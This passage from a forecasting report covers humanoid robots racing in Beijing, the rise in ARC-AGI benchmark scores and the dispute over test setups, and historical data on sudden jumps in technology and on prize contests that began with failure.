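Long legs and liquid cooling both suit a distance runner. A robot's speed is its step length times the number of steps it takes per second. The champion averaged about 7 metres per second, so if it took, say, 3.5 steps a second, each step would have been about 2 metres long. That is more than twice the length of its legs, so the motors have to throw the whole body forward at every step, then absorb the landing. Longer legs reduce the number of steps. Liquid carries heat away from a motor much better than air, which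 lets the motors keep up the effort for 50 minutes instead of one or two. Overheating stopped the forearms of WPI-CMU's Atlas in 2015.

Software must have improved too. The main change in the field since 2015 is that engineers now train robots to walk and run in simulation. A program simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. A neural network reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body and sets a target for each motor, many times a second. The program rewards copies that run well, and training adjusts the network to increase the reward. A simulated robot can fall a million times without damage, which removes the obstacle that kept the teams in Pomona from practising.

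The network then has to work on a real machine, which always differs from the simulated one. Atkeson and his colleagues listed the errors in their own models of a robot, including wrong masses, friction that varied with dust and temperature, and communication delays. Engineers now vary such quantities from one simulated copy to the next, so that the network learns to run with any of these values. Cassie learned to run by this method, which was already producing long runs four years before the first race in Beijing. It lost about six and a half minutes of its 53-minute run to two falls, one after a computer overheated and the other after it took a turn too fast.

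It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Simulation training was available to everyone in 2025, so it cannot by itself explain why the winning time fell so far within the following year. That favours the hardware explanation. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State who worked on Cassie, also thinks the race reflects the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance.

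That manufacturing base had grown quickly. About 17,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and Chinese companies made 14,000 of them, according to Yang and Li. Motors, gears and sensors are cheaper when factories make them by the thousand. Since 2024 Unitree has sold a small humanoid from about $16,000, roughly a hundredth of what DARPA paid for an early Atlas, and at that price a team can afford to break some. Honor, which moved from phones into robotics in about a year, already had engineers who knew how to cool compact electronics and get parts made quickly. Like DeepMind at CASP in 2018, it was a well-funded newcomer that overtook specialists soon after it arrived.

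### A forecast for 2028

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones. One milestone was a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. It counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible by around 2028.

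Nobody raced a robot over exactly 5 kilometres in Beijing, but the result seems to satisfy the question's wording. Honor's champion averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 kilometres, and no person has run that distance in less than 12 and a half minutes. The robot had two legs, steered itself and ran mostly on city roads. It fell near the end, long after the first 5 kilometres. A strict judge could object that the organisers had closed the roads and kept the robots in a separate lane from the human runners, but road races normally use closed roads, and the question did not require a robot that could cope with traffic.

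The researchers' median forecast was therefore about two years too late, a small error over a decade. A year earlier, in April 2025, the best humanoid still needed 38 minutes for each 5 kilometres, three times as long as a top runner, and anyone who checked the forecast then might well have called it too optimistic.

### Running and handling objects

A running robot's feet meet the ground thousands of times in much the same way, and a simulator can reproduce that contact well enough to train on. A robot's hand has to deal with objects that differ in shape, weight, stiffness and slipperiness, and a small error in where a finger lands can prevent it from getting a grip. In Pomona, robots earned the fewest points on the wall-cutting task, which required them to pick up a power tool, switch it on and guide it around a circle.

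Robots still have trouble with this first moment of contact. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), published in November, classifies how AI models that control robots fail on several collections of test tasks. Many-fingered hands most often failed to make the contact they needed, and most of their failed attempts did not complete even one stage of the task. Missing contact was also the usual problem in RoboCasa365, but in RoboLab the robot usually lost its hold on an object it had already grasped. These figures describe how robots fail, not how often, so they cannot show whether handling is improving more slowly than running did.

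Factories can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping the objects and their positions the same. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or one part about every 50 seconds. The work was useful and much faster than anything the robots in Pomona managed, but it was one job, and engineers had adapted the robots to it over several months. A warehouse or a car plant has little need for a machine that can run at 25 kilometres an hour, and Fern said after the Beijing race that the harder question was how a robot's running translates into productivity and eventually profit.

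## The ARC-AGI puzzles and three quick reversals

Robots learned to run by practising one movement millions of times in simulation. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that this kind of practice would not help. AI systems have since gone from failing almost completely to scoring above 95% on all three versions of the test. This took more than five years for ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months for ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup that suits the model.

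### What the puzzles ask

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this made-up example, dots are black cells and digits are colours:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
. . .     . . .     . . .     . . .     . . 3
2 . .  →  2 2 2     . . .  →  . . .     . . .  →  ?
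. . .     . . .     . 5 .     5 5 5     . . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be "extend the coloured cell to the right" or "fill its whole row". In the second example the 5 spreads both ways, which rules out extending only to the right, so the answer is a top row of 3s. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer with one wrong cell fails.

Chollet argued that skill at a single task, such as the board game Go, is little evidence of intelligence if developers can produce that skill with enough training. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that runs the tests, explains how the puzzles serve this aim. They require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Each puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help, and each gives too few examples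 for statistical pattern-matching. The official test puzzles are also kept secret. People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original secret set scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so when they say humans can solve 100% of the test, they mean that every puzzle is solvable, not that a typical person could solve them all.

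ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The organisers tested each game on ten members of the public. They also checked that random play would almost never complete a level.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. Very low scores reveal little about what a system can do, because an AI could score 0.5% across such games either by finishing only the first level of every game with almost four times the human number of actions, or by finishing only the first level of one game in thirteen at human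 speed.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

The table combines figures from the Foundation's paper with ARC Prize's *Results* and other pages. A dash means there is no cost figure.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | contest winner | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | late 2024 | leading contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, test version | 87.5% | perhaps $34,000 |
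| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, released version | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | contest winner, NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
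| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | contest winner, Fields Model | 91.25% | about $0.42 or less |

Contest entries and commercial models are tested on different secret puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little. Sources also disagree on the results of the 2024 contest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits a team called MindsAI with 55.5%.

The cost of o3's record is uncertain. Data Phoenix reported about $200 per puzzle for o3's cheaper mode and $3,400 for the expensive mode, which scored 87.5%. It also reported that the expensive mode used 172 times as much computing, which implies a cost of $34,400 per puzzle. The $3,400 figure would fit a cheaper-mode cost of $20, so the article may have mixed two estimates. Either way, the price of a high score later fell enormously. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives contest entries a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles,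 and the 2026 winner scored above 90% on harder puzzles under a limit of this kind.

### How contestants and companies solved them

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as flipping or recolouring a grid, until one combination reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. This approach dominated for about three years. In 2024 contestants had more success with test-time training, which trains a neural network further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. NVARC won the 2025 contest by combining test-time training with a large supply of artificial puzzles, using a model small enough for the contest's computing limit.

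AI companies instead trained much larger language models on much more text between 2019 and 2024, which barely helped with ARC-AGI-1. Even in March 2026, models that answered without first reasoning at length did poorly on it. The breakthrough came with reasoning models such as o3, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", but objects that a system can solve such puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, which is impossible for most real problems because nobody can check the answers in advance. The 2020 winner had used such a search to solve a fifth of the puzzles.

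Better reasoning and more computation also raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the company Poetiq scored 54% with a program that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers. ARC Prize reported this result alongside the 37.6% scored by Opus 4.5, the best model working alone. By the following summer, several models scored about 90% without such a program.

### The games and the test setup

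On ARC-AGI-3, the reported size of the jump depends heavily on the test setup.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
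| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports 81.2%. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup by either figure, and slightly behind it on the adapted one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the conversation gets too long. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% however much reasoning it was allowed, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. Losing its reasoning between moves was evidently this model's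 main obstacle.

The adapted setup was also cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run on it cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while its best standard run cost about $475 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup makes comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it had, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%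 exaggerates the difference between the models.

By either of two rough calculations, the better model accounts for more than half of OpenAI's jump. Between July and September, OpenAI's published score rose by 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. The new model gained 55 points on the standard setup, which leaves 37 for the adapted setup. But if the two settings would have tripled the old model's score on the same secret games, to about 23%, they would have added only about 16 points to it.

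Outsiders went further on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, against 13% on the standard setup. This is weaker evidence than a score on secret games, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. In the Foundation's tests, one team's setup raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

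Contestants combined some of these ideas with much smaller models. Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, played by writing and running Python code. The team won in December with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. This doesn't show that the small model is more capable, because the contest used its own secret games and let teams build whatever they liked around a model.

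### Forecasts at each launch

Most of the recorded forecasts were about particular systems rather than dates. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Data Phoenix reported that o3 was not expected to exceed 20% even in its expensive mode. The released version scored 3% two months later, so the forecast was right as far as anyone can tell, although OpenAI had tested a more powerful version in December. But the forecast did not indicate that other models would pass 85% within fifteen months.

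Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the organisers expected that even an AI that could complete a game would need many more actions than people to explore it. Within six months, this proved wrong. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person.

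The organisers' predictions about test setups were more accurate. In their launch paper, they predicted significant progress on setups in 2026 and expected the best general ideas to end up inside the companies' own products. Both happened within months. They also ruled out special setups for official scores, but in September ARC Prize began publishing adapted scores beside the standard ones. A forecaster who was asked in March whether any model would exceed 85% by December would now be right or wrong depending on which score counted.

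Critics made vaguer forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but suspected that "loads of problems" would appear on open-ended real-world tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the next version solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. That fits Marcus's suspicion, but one reviewer's impression is not enough to confirm it, and Marcus named no test. None of these forecasts included a probability, and forecasting sites seem to have no odds from the three launches that could be scored.

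A trend-line forecast of the best ARC-AGI-3 score would have depended heavily on whether it included one model, Opus 5. Suppose a forecaster had assumed that the odds corresponding to the best score (the score divided by its distance from 100%) grow by a constant factor each day. A trend line based on the March score and GPT-5.6 Sol's score in early July would have given about 27% for 2 September. Adding Opus 5's score two weeks later would have raised that forecast to about 65%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup. The same line gives about 97% for mid-November, when the best standard score was around 80%.

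### Why each version lasted less time

The organisers' grand prize required a score of 85%, which serves as a common threshold for the three versions. ARC-AGI-1 had been out for 61 months when o3 passed that score. The wait was at most 15 months for ARC-AGI-2 and five months for ARC-AGI-3 on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 after eight months.

Contestants took longer than the companies. None reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1 while the contest used it, and four teams passed that score on ARC-AGI-2, but only in the 2026 contest. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

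The shrinking lifetimes partly reflect growing attention. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered two contests that paid out nearly $1 million, and AI companies advertised their ARC scores when they launched models. With the same effort, ARC-AGI-1 would therefore probably have lasted less than five years.

### General ability or practice for the test

The companies' models may have become steadily more capable and passed each test in turn. Alternatively, developers may have trained them for a famous test whose format they knew. Anyone who favours the first explanation has to explain why o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 and then almost completely failed ARC-AGI-2.

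People need about ten times as long for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. If the newer puzzles also take ten times as many steps, each with the same chance of error, the formula for the desert race predicts an ARC-AGI-2 score equal to the ARC-AGI-1 score raised to the tenth power. Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the released o3 a score of 53% on ARC-AGI-1, which implies 0.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its actual score was 3%. Fable 5's 98.5% implies 86%, and it scored 89.2%. The formula usually predicts scores that are too low for models in between, but it shows that steady improvement could produce both the failure and the quick recovery. The improvement might still be specific to grid puzzles, since practice on them would raise both scores.

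There is good evidence that developers' models had seen such puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the version of o3 tested in December 2024 on part of the public set, which the rules allowed. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model translated the digits in a grid into the colours that ARC puzzles use in its reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The Foundation also notes that a developer could produce millions of training examples by having a model invent puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and keeping the successes. Those examples could cover most of what the secret puzzles contain without the developer seeing any of them.

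Familiarity alone doesn't show how many points the training added. A small model entered in the 2026 contest is more informative. It had only 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's count, and its makers trained it from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, close to Opus 4.5's result a year earlier. No one would credit such a model with broad ability, so a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require it.

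ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence of general ability, because the organisers deliberately made its secret games different from the public ones. Three companies reached at least 97% on the adapted setup within about ten weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which does not resemble grid games. Gains on computer use were much smaller. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, while their scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup differed by 55 points.

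The models also rank differently on the two tests, which is hard to explain with a single scale of general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. ARC Prize's list mixes test setups, which may explain part of this reversal, but even triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the games would be far below Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Something besides general reasoning must have improved, such as the ability to explore and remember over a long series of moves. Developers may have trained for that because ARC-AGI-3 measures it, or because customers want agents that can do long tasks.

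General reasoning probably explains most of the change on ARC-AGI-1, while practice with the format probably contributed more on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 jump is too large and too widely shared to be explained by the setup alone, but outsiders can't tell how much targeted training contributed to it.

The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without ARC-like tasks, and compare the scores. Only a developer can do that, but the organisers could write new games that are as hard for people as the existing ones but work differently, and run the current models on them unchanged. A large drop in scores would suggest that the models had practised for the test. Results on unrelated tasks that nobody has had a reason to practise would also be useful, particularly if they rose at the same time as the ARC scores, which would suggest a more general improvement.

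The organisers would have to choose the new games without first checking that AI fails them. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will probably not meet this condition, because it is meant to test the ability to invent new ideas, which the organisers think current systems lack. Low scores at its launch would therefore be weak evidence that the earlier gains were narrow.

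## How often progress jumps and how often contests stay unwon

The turnarounds in desert driving, protein structures, olympiad mathematics, humanoid robots and the ARC-AGI puzzles are famous because somebody eventually succeeded. They are weak evidence of how often failure leads to success, because people soon forget the contests that nobody won. A forecaster needs a comparison group that includes contests with steady progress, prizes that took a long time to win and prizes that were abandoned.

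### Jumps in 38 measures of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The researchers then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends studied as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and the group's summary tables use 38.

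To size a jump, the researchers estimate how fast the record had been improving and work out how many years the new gain would have taken at that pace. They then subtract the years that actually passed. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, make a simple example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the warmest known superconductor worked at about 4 kelvin in 1911 and at 35 kelvin in 1986, a gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 kelvin:

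(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141 years, minus the 1 year that passed = 140 years

The estimate in years depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If the record had been growing by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, the rate would have been about 2.9% a year, and the same gain would equal only about 33 years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump "moderate" if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and "large" if it is worth more. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Ten events were both large and robust.

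| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
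| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium ceramic, 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Of another 53 events, five were robust but only moderate in size, and the other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much. Grace expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

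The number of years is a poor guide to how much an event mattered. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Penicillin mattered, but it produced no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis.

The 1919 transatlantic flight resembles a contest, and the Daily Mail had offered a cash prize for it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) reports that ocean liners had reached 26 knots by 1909 and that the winning plane averaged 106. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set this record until they had the range to cross about 1,600 miles of ocean. Grace thinks people could have foreseen the jump in speed that missiles brought in 1957 in a similar way. Rockets were gaining speed faster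 than planes, and any rocket with enough range to cross the Atlantic would have to be far faster than a plane.

### How common the jumps were

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. Many of the records cover centuries, so the chance of a large, robust jump was only about 0.1% per trend per year. The two AI measures, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in image recognition, had no jump worth ten years of progress.

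Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Eleven of the 16 such trends had a large jump. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had one. This fits the idea that progress is smoother where many people are trying hard to improve something, though six trends is a very small sample.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in 15 trends, and in 14 of those trends at least one change came with a jump. After the 1987 ceramic, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

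AI Impacts warns that its researchers looked for trends with jumps, so the 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

### Objections to the count

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and read about each one. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big jump, among them aviation, radar and aluminium. He guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of these jumps as large and robust, or 8% of the 50 technologies.

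An AI Impacts researcher replied that even 8% might be too high, because the group's 32% applied to candidates that had already passed some screening. But where the lists overlapped, AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven technologies that Sempere rated big, slightly more than the third he had assumed.

Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgments are looser because he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and measured nothing. One of his 12, the transistor, looks doubtful. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate when the type of transistor he had in mind appeared.

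His figures also cover a technology's whole history. Leaving out printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. If 24% of technologies jump and those that do wait about that long, the chance of a big jump in any given three years is less than 1%.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier pace makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every year, even a moderate jump requires an extra improvement of about a thousandfold. The size of a jump depends just as much on which earlier trend is used. AlphaFold 2's gain on the hardest proteins in 2020 was worth about 14 years of progress at the average pace since 1994, but less than one year at the pace of 2016 to 2018.

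According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky says that progress can look gradual once people know which measure to graph, even if it did not look that way at the time. One of Sempere's readers went further and argued that anybody who searches enough archives can make any development look continuous. Sempere answered that he had not done this, and that if he had, the true share of big jumps would be higher than 24%. His answer defends his count but does not help forecasters choose the right measure in advance.

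Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, raised the objection that matters most for AI during the debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He asked why the lengths of bridges should be evidence about whether a much better AI algorithm exists. Yudkowsky agreed that they shouldn't be. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that history, including the history of computer science, shows how lumpy ideas are when thousands or millions of people contribute. Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, said the data show only how often people who put a lot of resources into improving something find one innovation that improves it greatly.

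Cotra's version is easier to defend, but it leaves less evidence. Few people were trying to maximise the altitude of a shell or the size of a ship for its own sake, so most of the large jumps would count for little. Past jumps also don't settle how likely one is in AI. Sempere raised his estimate of a large, robust jump to 30% for AI, using a method he admitted was unprincipled. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* accepted 24% as a reasonable general rate, but put the chance of the kind of AI jump under debate far below 5%, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong.

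None of this covers contests that go from no winners to several. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes measures that rise from zero to their first positive value, because otherwise every new product would count as a jump. Contests therefore need to be counted separately.

### Sixteen challenges that began with failure

The table lists public challenges whose target nobody met at the first attempt. Five are the famous cases. Six are well-known prizes and tests, chosen because they had clear outcomes, went slowly or failed. The other five are from NASA's Centennial Challenges, a series of prizes for inventors. These five opened before 2013 and had no winner at their first competition.

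| Challenge | Opened | First result | Outcome | Years from first failure to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer prize (human-powered flight) | 1959 | 1961: flew, but not the whole course | won 1977 | 16 |
| Sikorsky prize (human-powered helicopter) | 1980 | 1989: hovered for about 7 seconds | won 2013 | 24 |
| Loebner Prize (passing as human in conversation) | 1990 | 1991: main prizes unclaimed | lapsed after 2019 | – |
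| CASP (hardest proteins) | 1994 | 1994: essentially random | met 2020 | 26 |
| DARPA desert race | 2003 | 2004: no finisher | won 2005 | 1.6 |
| NASA Strong Tether | 2005 | 2005: no winner | closed 2011 | – |
| NASA Power Beaming | 2005 | 2005: no winner | won 2009 | 4 |
| NASA Lunar Lander | 2006 | 2006: no winner | easier level won 2008, harder level 2009 | 2 to 3 |
| Netflix Prize (predicting film ratings) | 2006 | 2007: 8.4% better, 10% needed | won 2009 | 2 |
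| NASA Regolith Excavation (digging simulated moon soil) | 2007 | 2007: no winner | won 2009 | 2.4 |
| Google Lunar X Prize | 2007 | no launch by the first deadline | closed 2018 | – |
| NASA Sample Return Robot | 2012 | 2012: no winner | won 2016 | 4 |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | 2012 | 2013: no full marks | met 2015 | 1.5 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2014 | 2016: 58%, 90% needed | contest lapsed; models passed 90% in 2019 | about 3 |
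| Olympiad gold medal for an AI | 2019 | 2024: one point short | met 2025 | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (85%) | 2019 | 2020: about 20% | met 2024 | 4.6 |

The Kremer prize went unwon for 17 years, and then a new design won it within months. The British industrialist Henry Kremer offered it for a human-powered flight around a figure-eight course with turning points half a mile apart. The aircraft had to clear a ten-foot hurdle at the start and at the end, according to AeroVironment's *33rd Anniversary of the First Human Powered Flight* (2010). Students in Southampton built and flew the first human-powered aircraft in 1961, but they and others failed to complete the course. Vice's *Today Yesterday* counts more than 50 unsuccessful attempts. The engineer Paul MacCready then won with the Gossamer Condor, six months after first trying out his design (AeroVironment's *Gossamer Condor*).

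Earlier entrants had built faster, more agile aircraft. The power needed for level flight is weight times speed, divided by the ratio of lift to drag, so an aircraft that flies half as fast needs half the power if its weight and that ratio stay the same. The Gossamer Condor covered 1.35 miles in about seven and a half minutes, or about 11 miles an hour. The long run of failures before it was mostly evidence about the faster kind of aircraft.

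Prizes from a single sponsor can differ widely in difficulty. MacCready's team won Kremer's next prize, for crossing the English Channel, two years after its first. But another Kremer prize, which the University of Houston describes as a 26-mile marathon in under an hour, is still listed in *Competitions for Human-Powered Flight*.

The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back high-definition images. After two extensions, XPRIZE, which ran the contest, gave up in January 2018, when none of the five remaining teams could launch by the end of March. It wrote that "we did expect a winner by now" and blamed fundraising and regulation as well as technical difficulty. Money was evidently a large part of the problem. A private company landed a working spacecraft in 2024, with NASA as its main customer.

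NASA's Strong Tether prize shows that a target can look modest and still be too hard to meet. To win, an entrant had to make a stronger tether than its rivals and then beat NASA's own "house tether", which was made of existing material (*NASA Details Cash Prizes for Space Privatization*). Nobody claimed the prize in six years.

The two language contests ended before programs succeeded at their tasks, so a closed contest doesn't show that its problem stayed unsolved. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether programs could tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Its organisers held one competition, in 2016, and language models passed 90% accuracy about three years later. The Loebner Prize lapsed after 2019, a few years before chatbots could regularly pass as human in short conversations.

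### The share won within three years

Six of the 16 targets (38%) were met within three years of a failed first attempt. They are the desert race, the Robotics Challenge, the olympiad medal, the Netflix Prize and NASA's lander and excavation prizes. The percentage depends on how the doubtful cases are counted.

| Way of counting | Successes within three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 challenges | 6 of 16 | 38% |
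| Counting the Winograd test as a success | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Leaving out two near misses (Netflix and the olympiad) | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Leaving out the five famous cases | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Adding five prizes withdrawn before a competition | 6 of 21 | 29% |
| Leaving out the famous cases and adding the withdrawn prizes | 3 of 16 | 19% |

The near misses are doubtful examples of turnarounds, because a turnaround starts from general failure. The best Netflix team had achieved most of the required improvement after one year, and the first serious olympiad entry missed gold by one point.

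The five withdrawn prizes are doubtful cases of unwon contests because nobody really tested their targets. NASA's *Challenge Winners* lists five Centennial Challenges that never produced a winner: Strong Tether and four that seem to have closed without a competition (Moon Rox, Nanolaunch, Night Rover and UAV Ops). Those four are withdrawn prizes, and the fifth is the $10 million Archon Genomics X Prize for fast, cheap sequencing of human genomes.

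The NASA prizes are the only part of the table that is not hand-picked, and they give a similar range. Of the five prizes whose first competition failed, two had a winner within three years. Including the four withdrawn prizes makes it two of nine.

The choice of a three-year limit affects the count even more than the doubtful cases do. With a five-year limit, the count rises from six to nine of 16, or 56%, because Power Beaming, Sample Return Robot and ARC-AGI-1 all took between four and five years. Including the Winograd test would make it ten. The remaining successes in the table took at least 16 years.

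That gap may reflect sponsors' behavior more than the technology. Sponsors often close a contest after several years without a winner, as NASA and XPRIZE did, so only an unusually patient sponsor can record a success after ten or twenty years. A forecaster should not conclude that a problem still unsolved after five years will take another decade.

Sixteen cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even in a random sample of that size, six successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 61%. These cases were not randomly sampled, and they mix flying machines with language tests. The table also cannot show how much prize money, rule changes or the number of entrants affected the outcomes. For example, NASA made its Power Beaming target harder from one competition to the next, so the four-year wait overstates how long the original target would have lasted.

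### Whether prizes speed up invention

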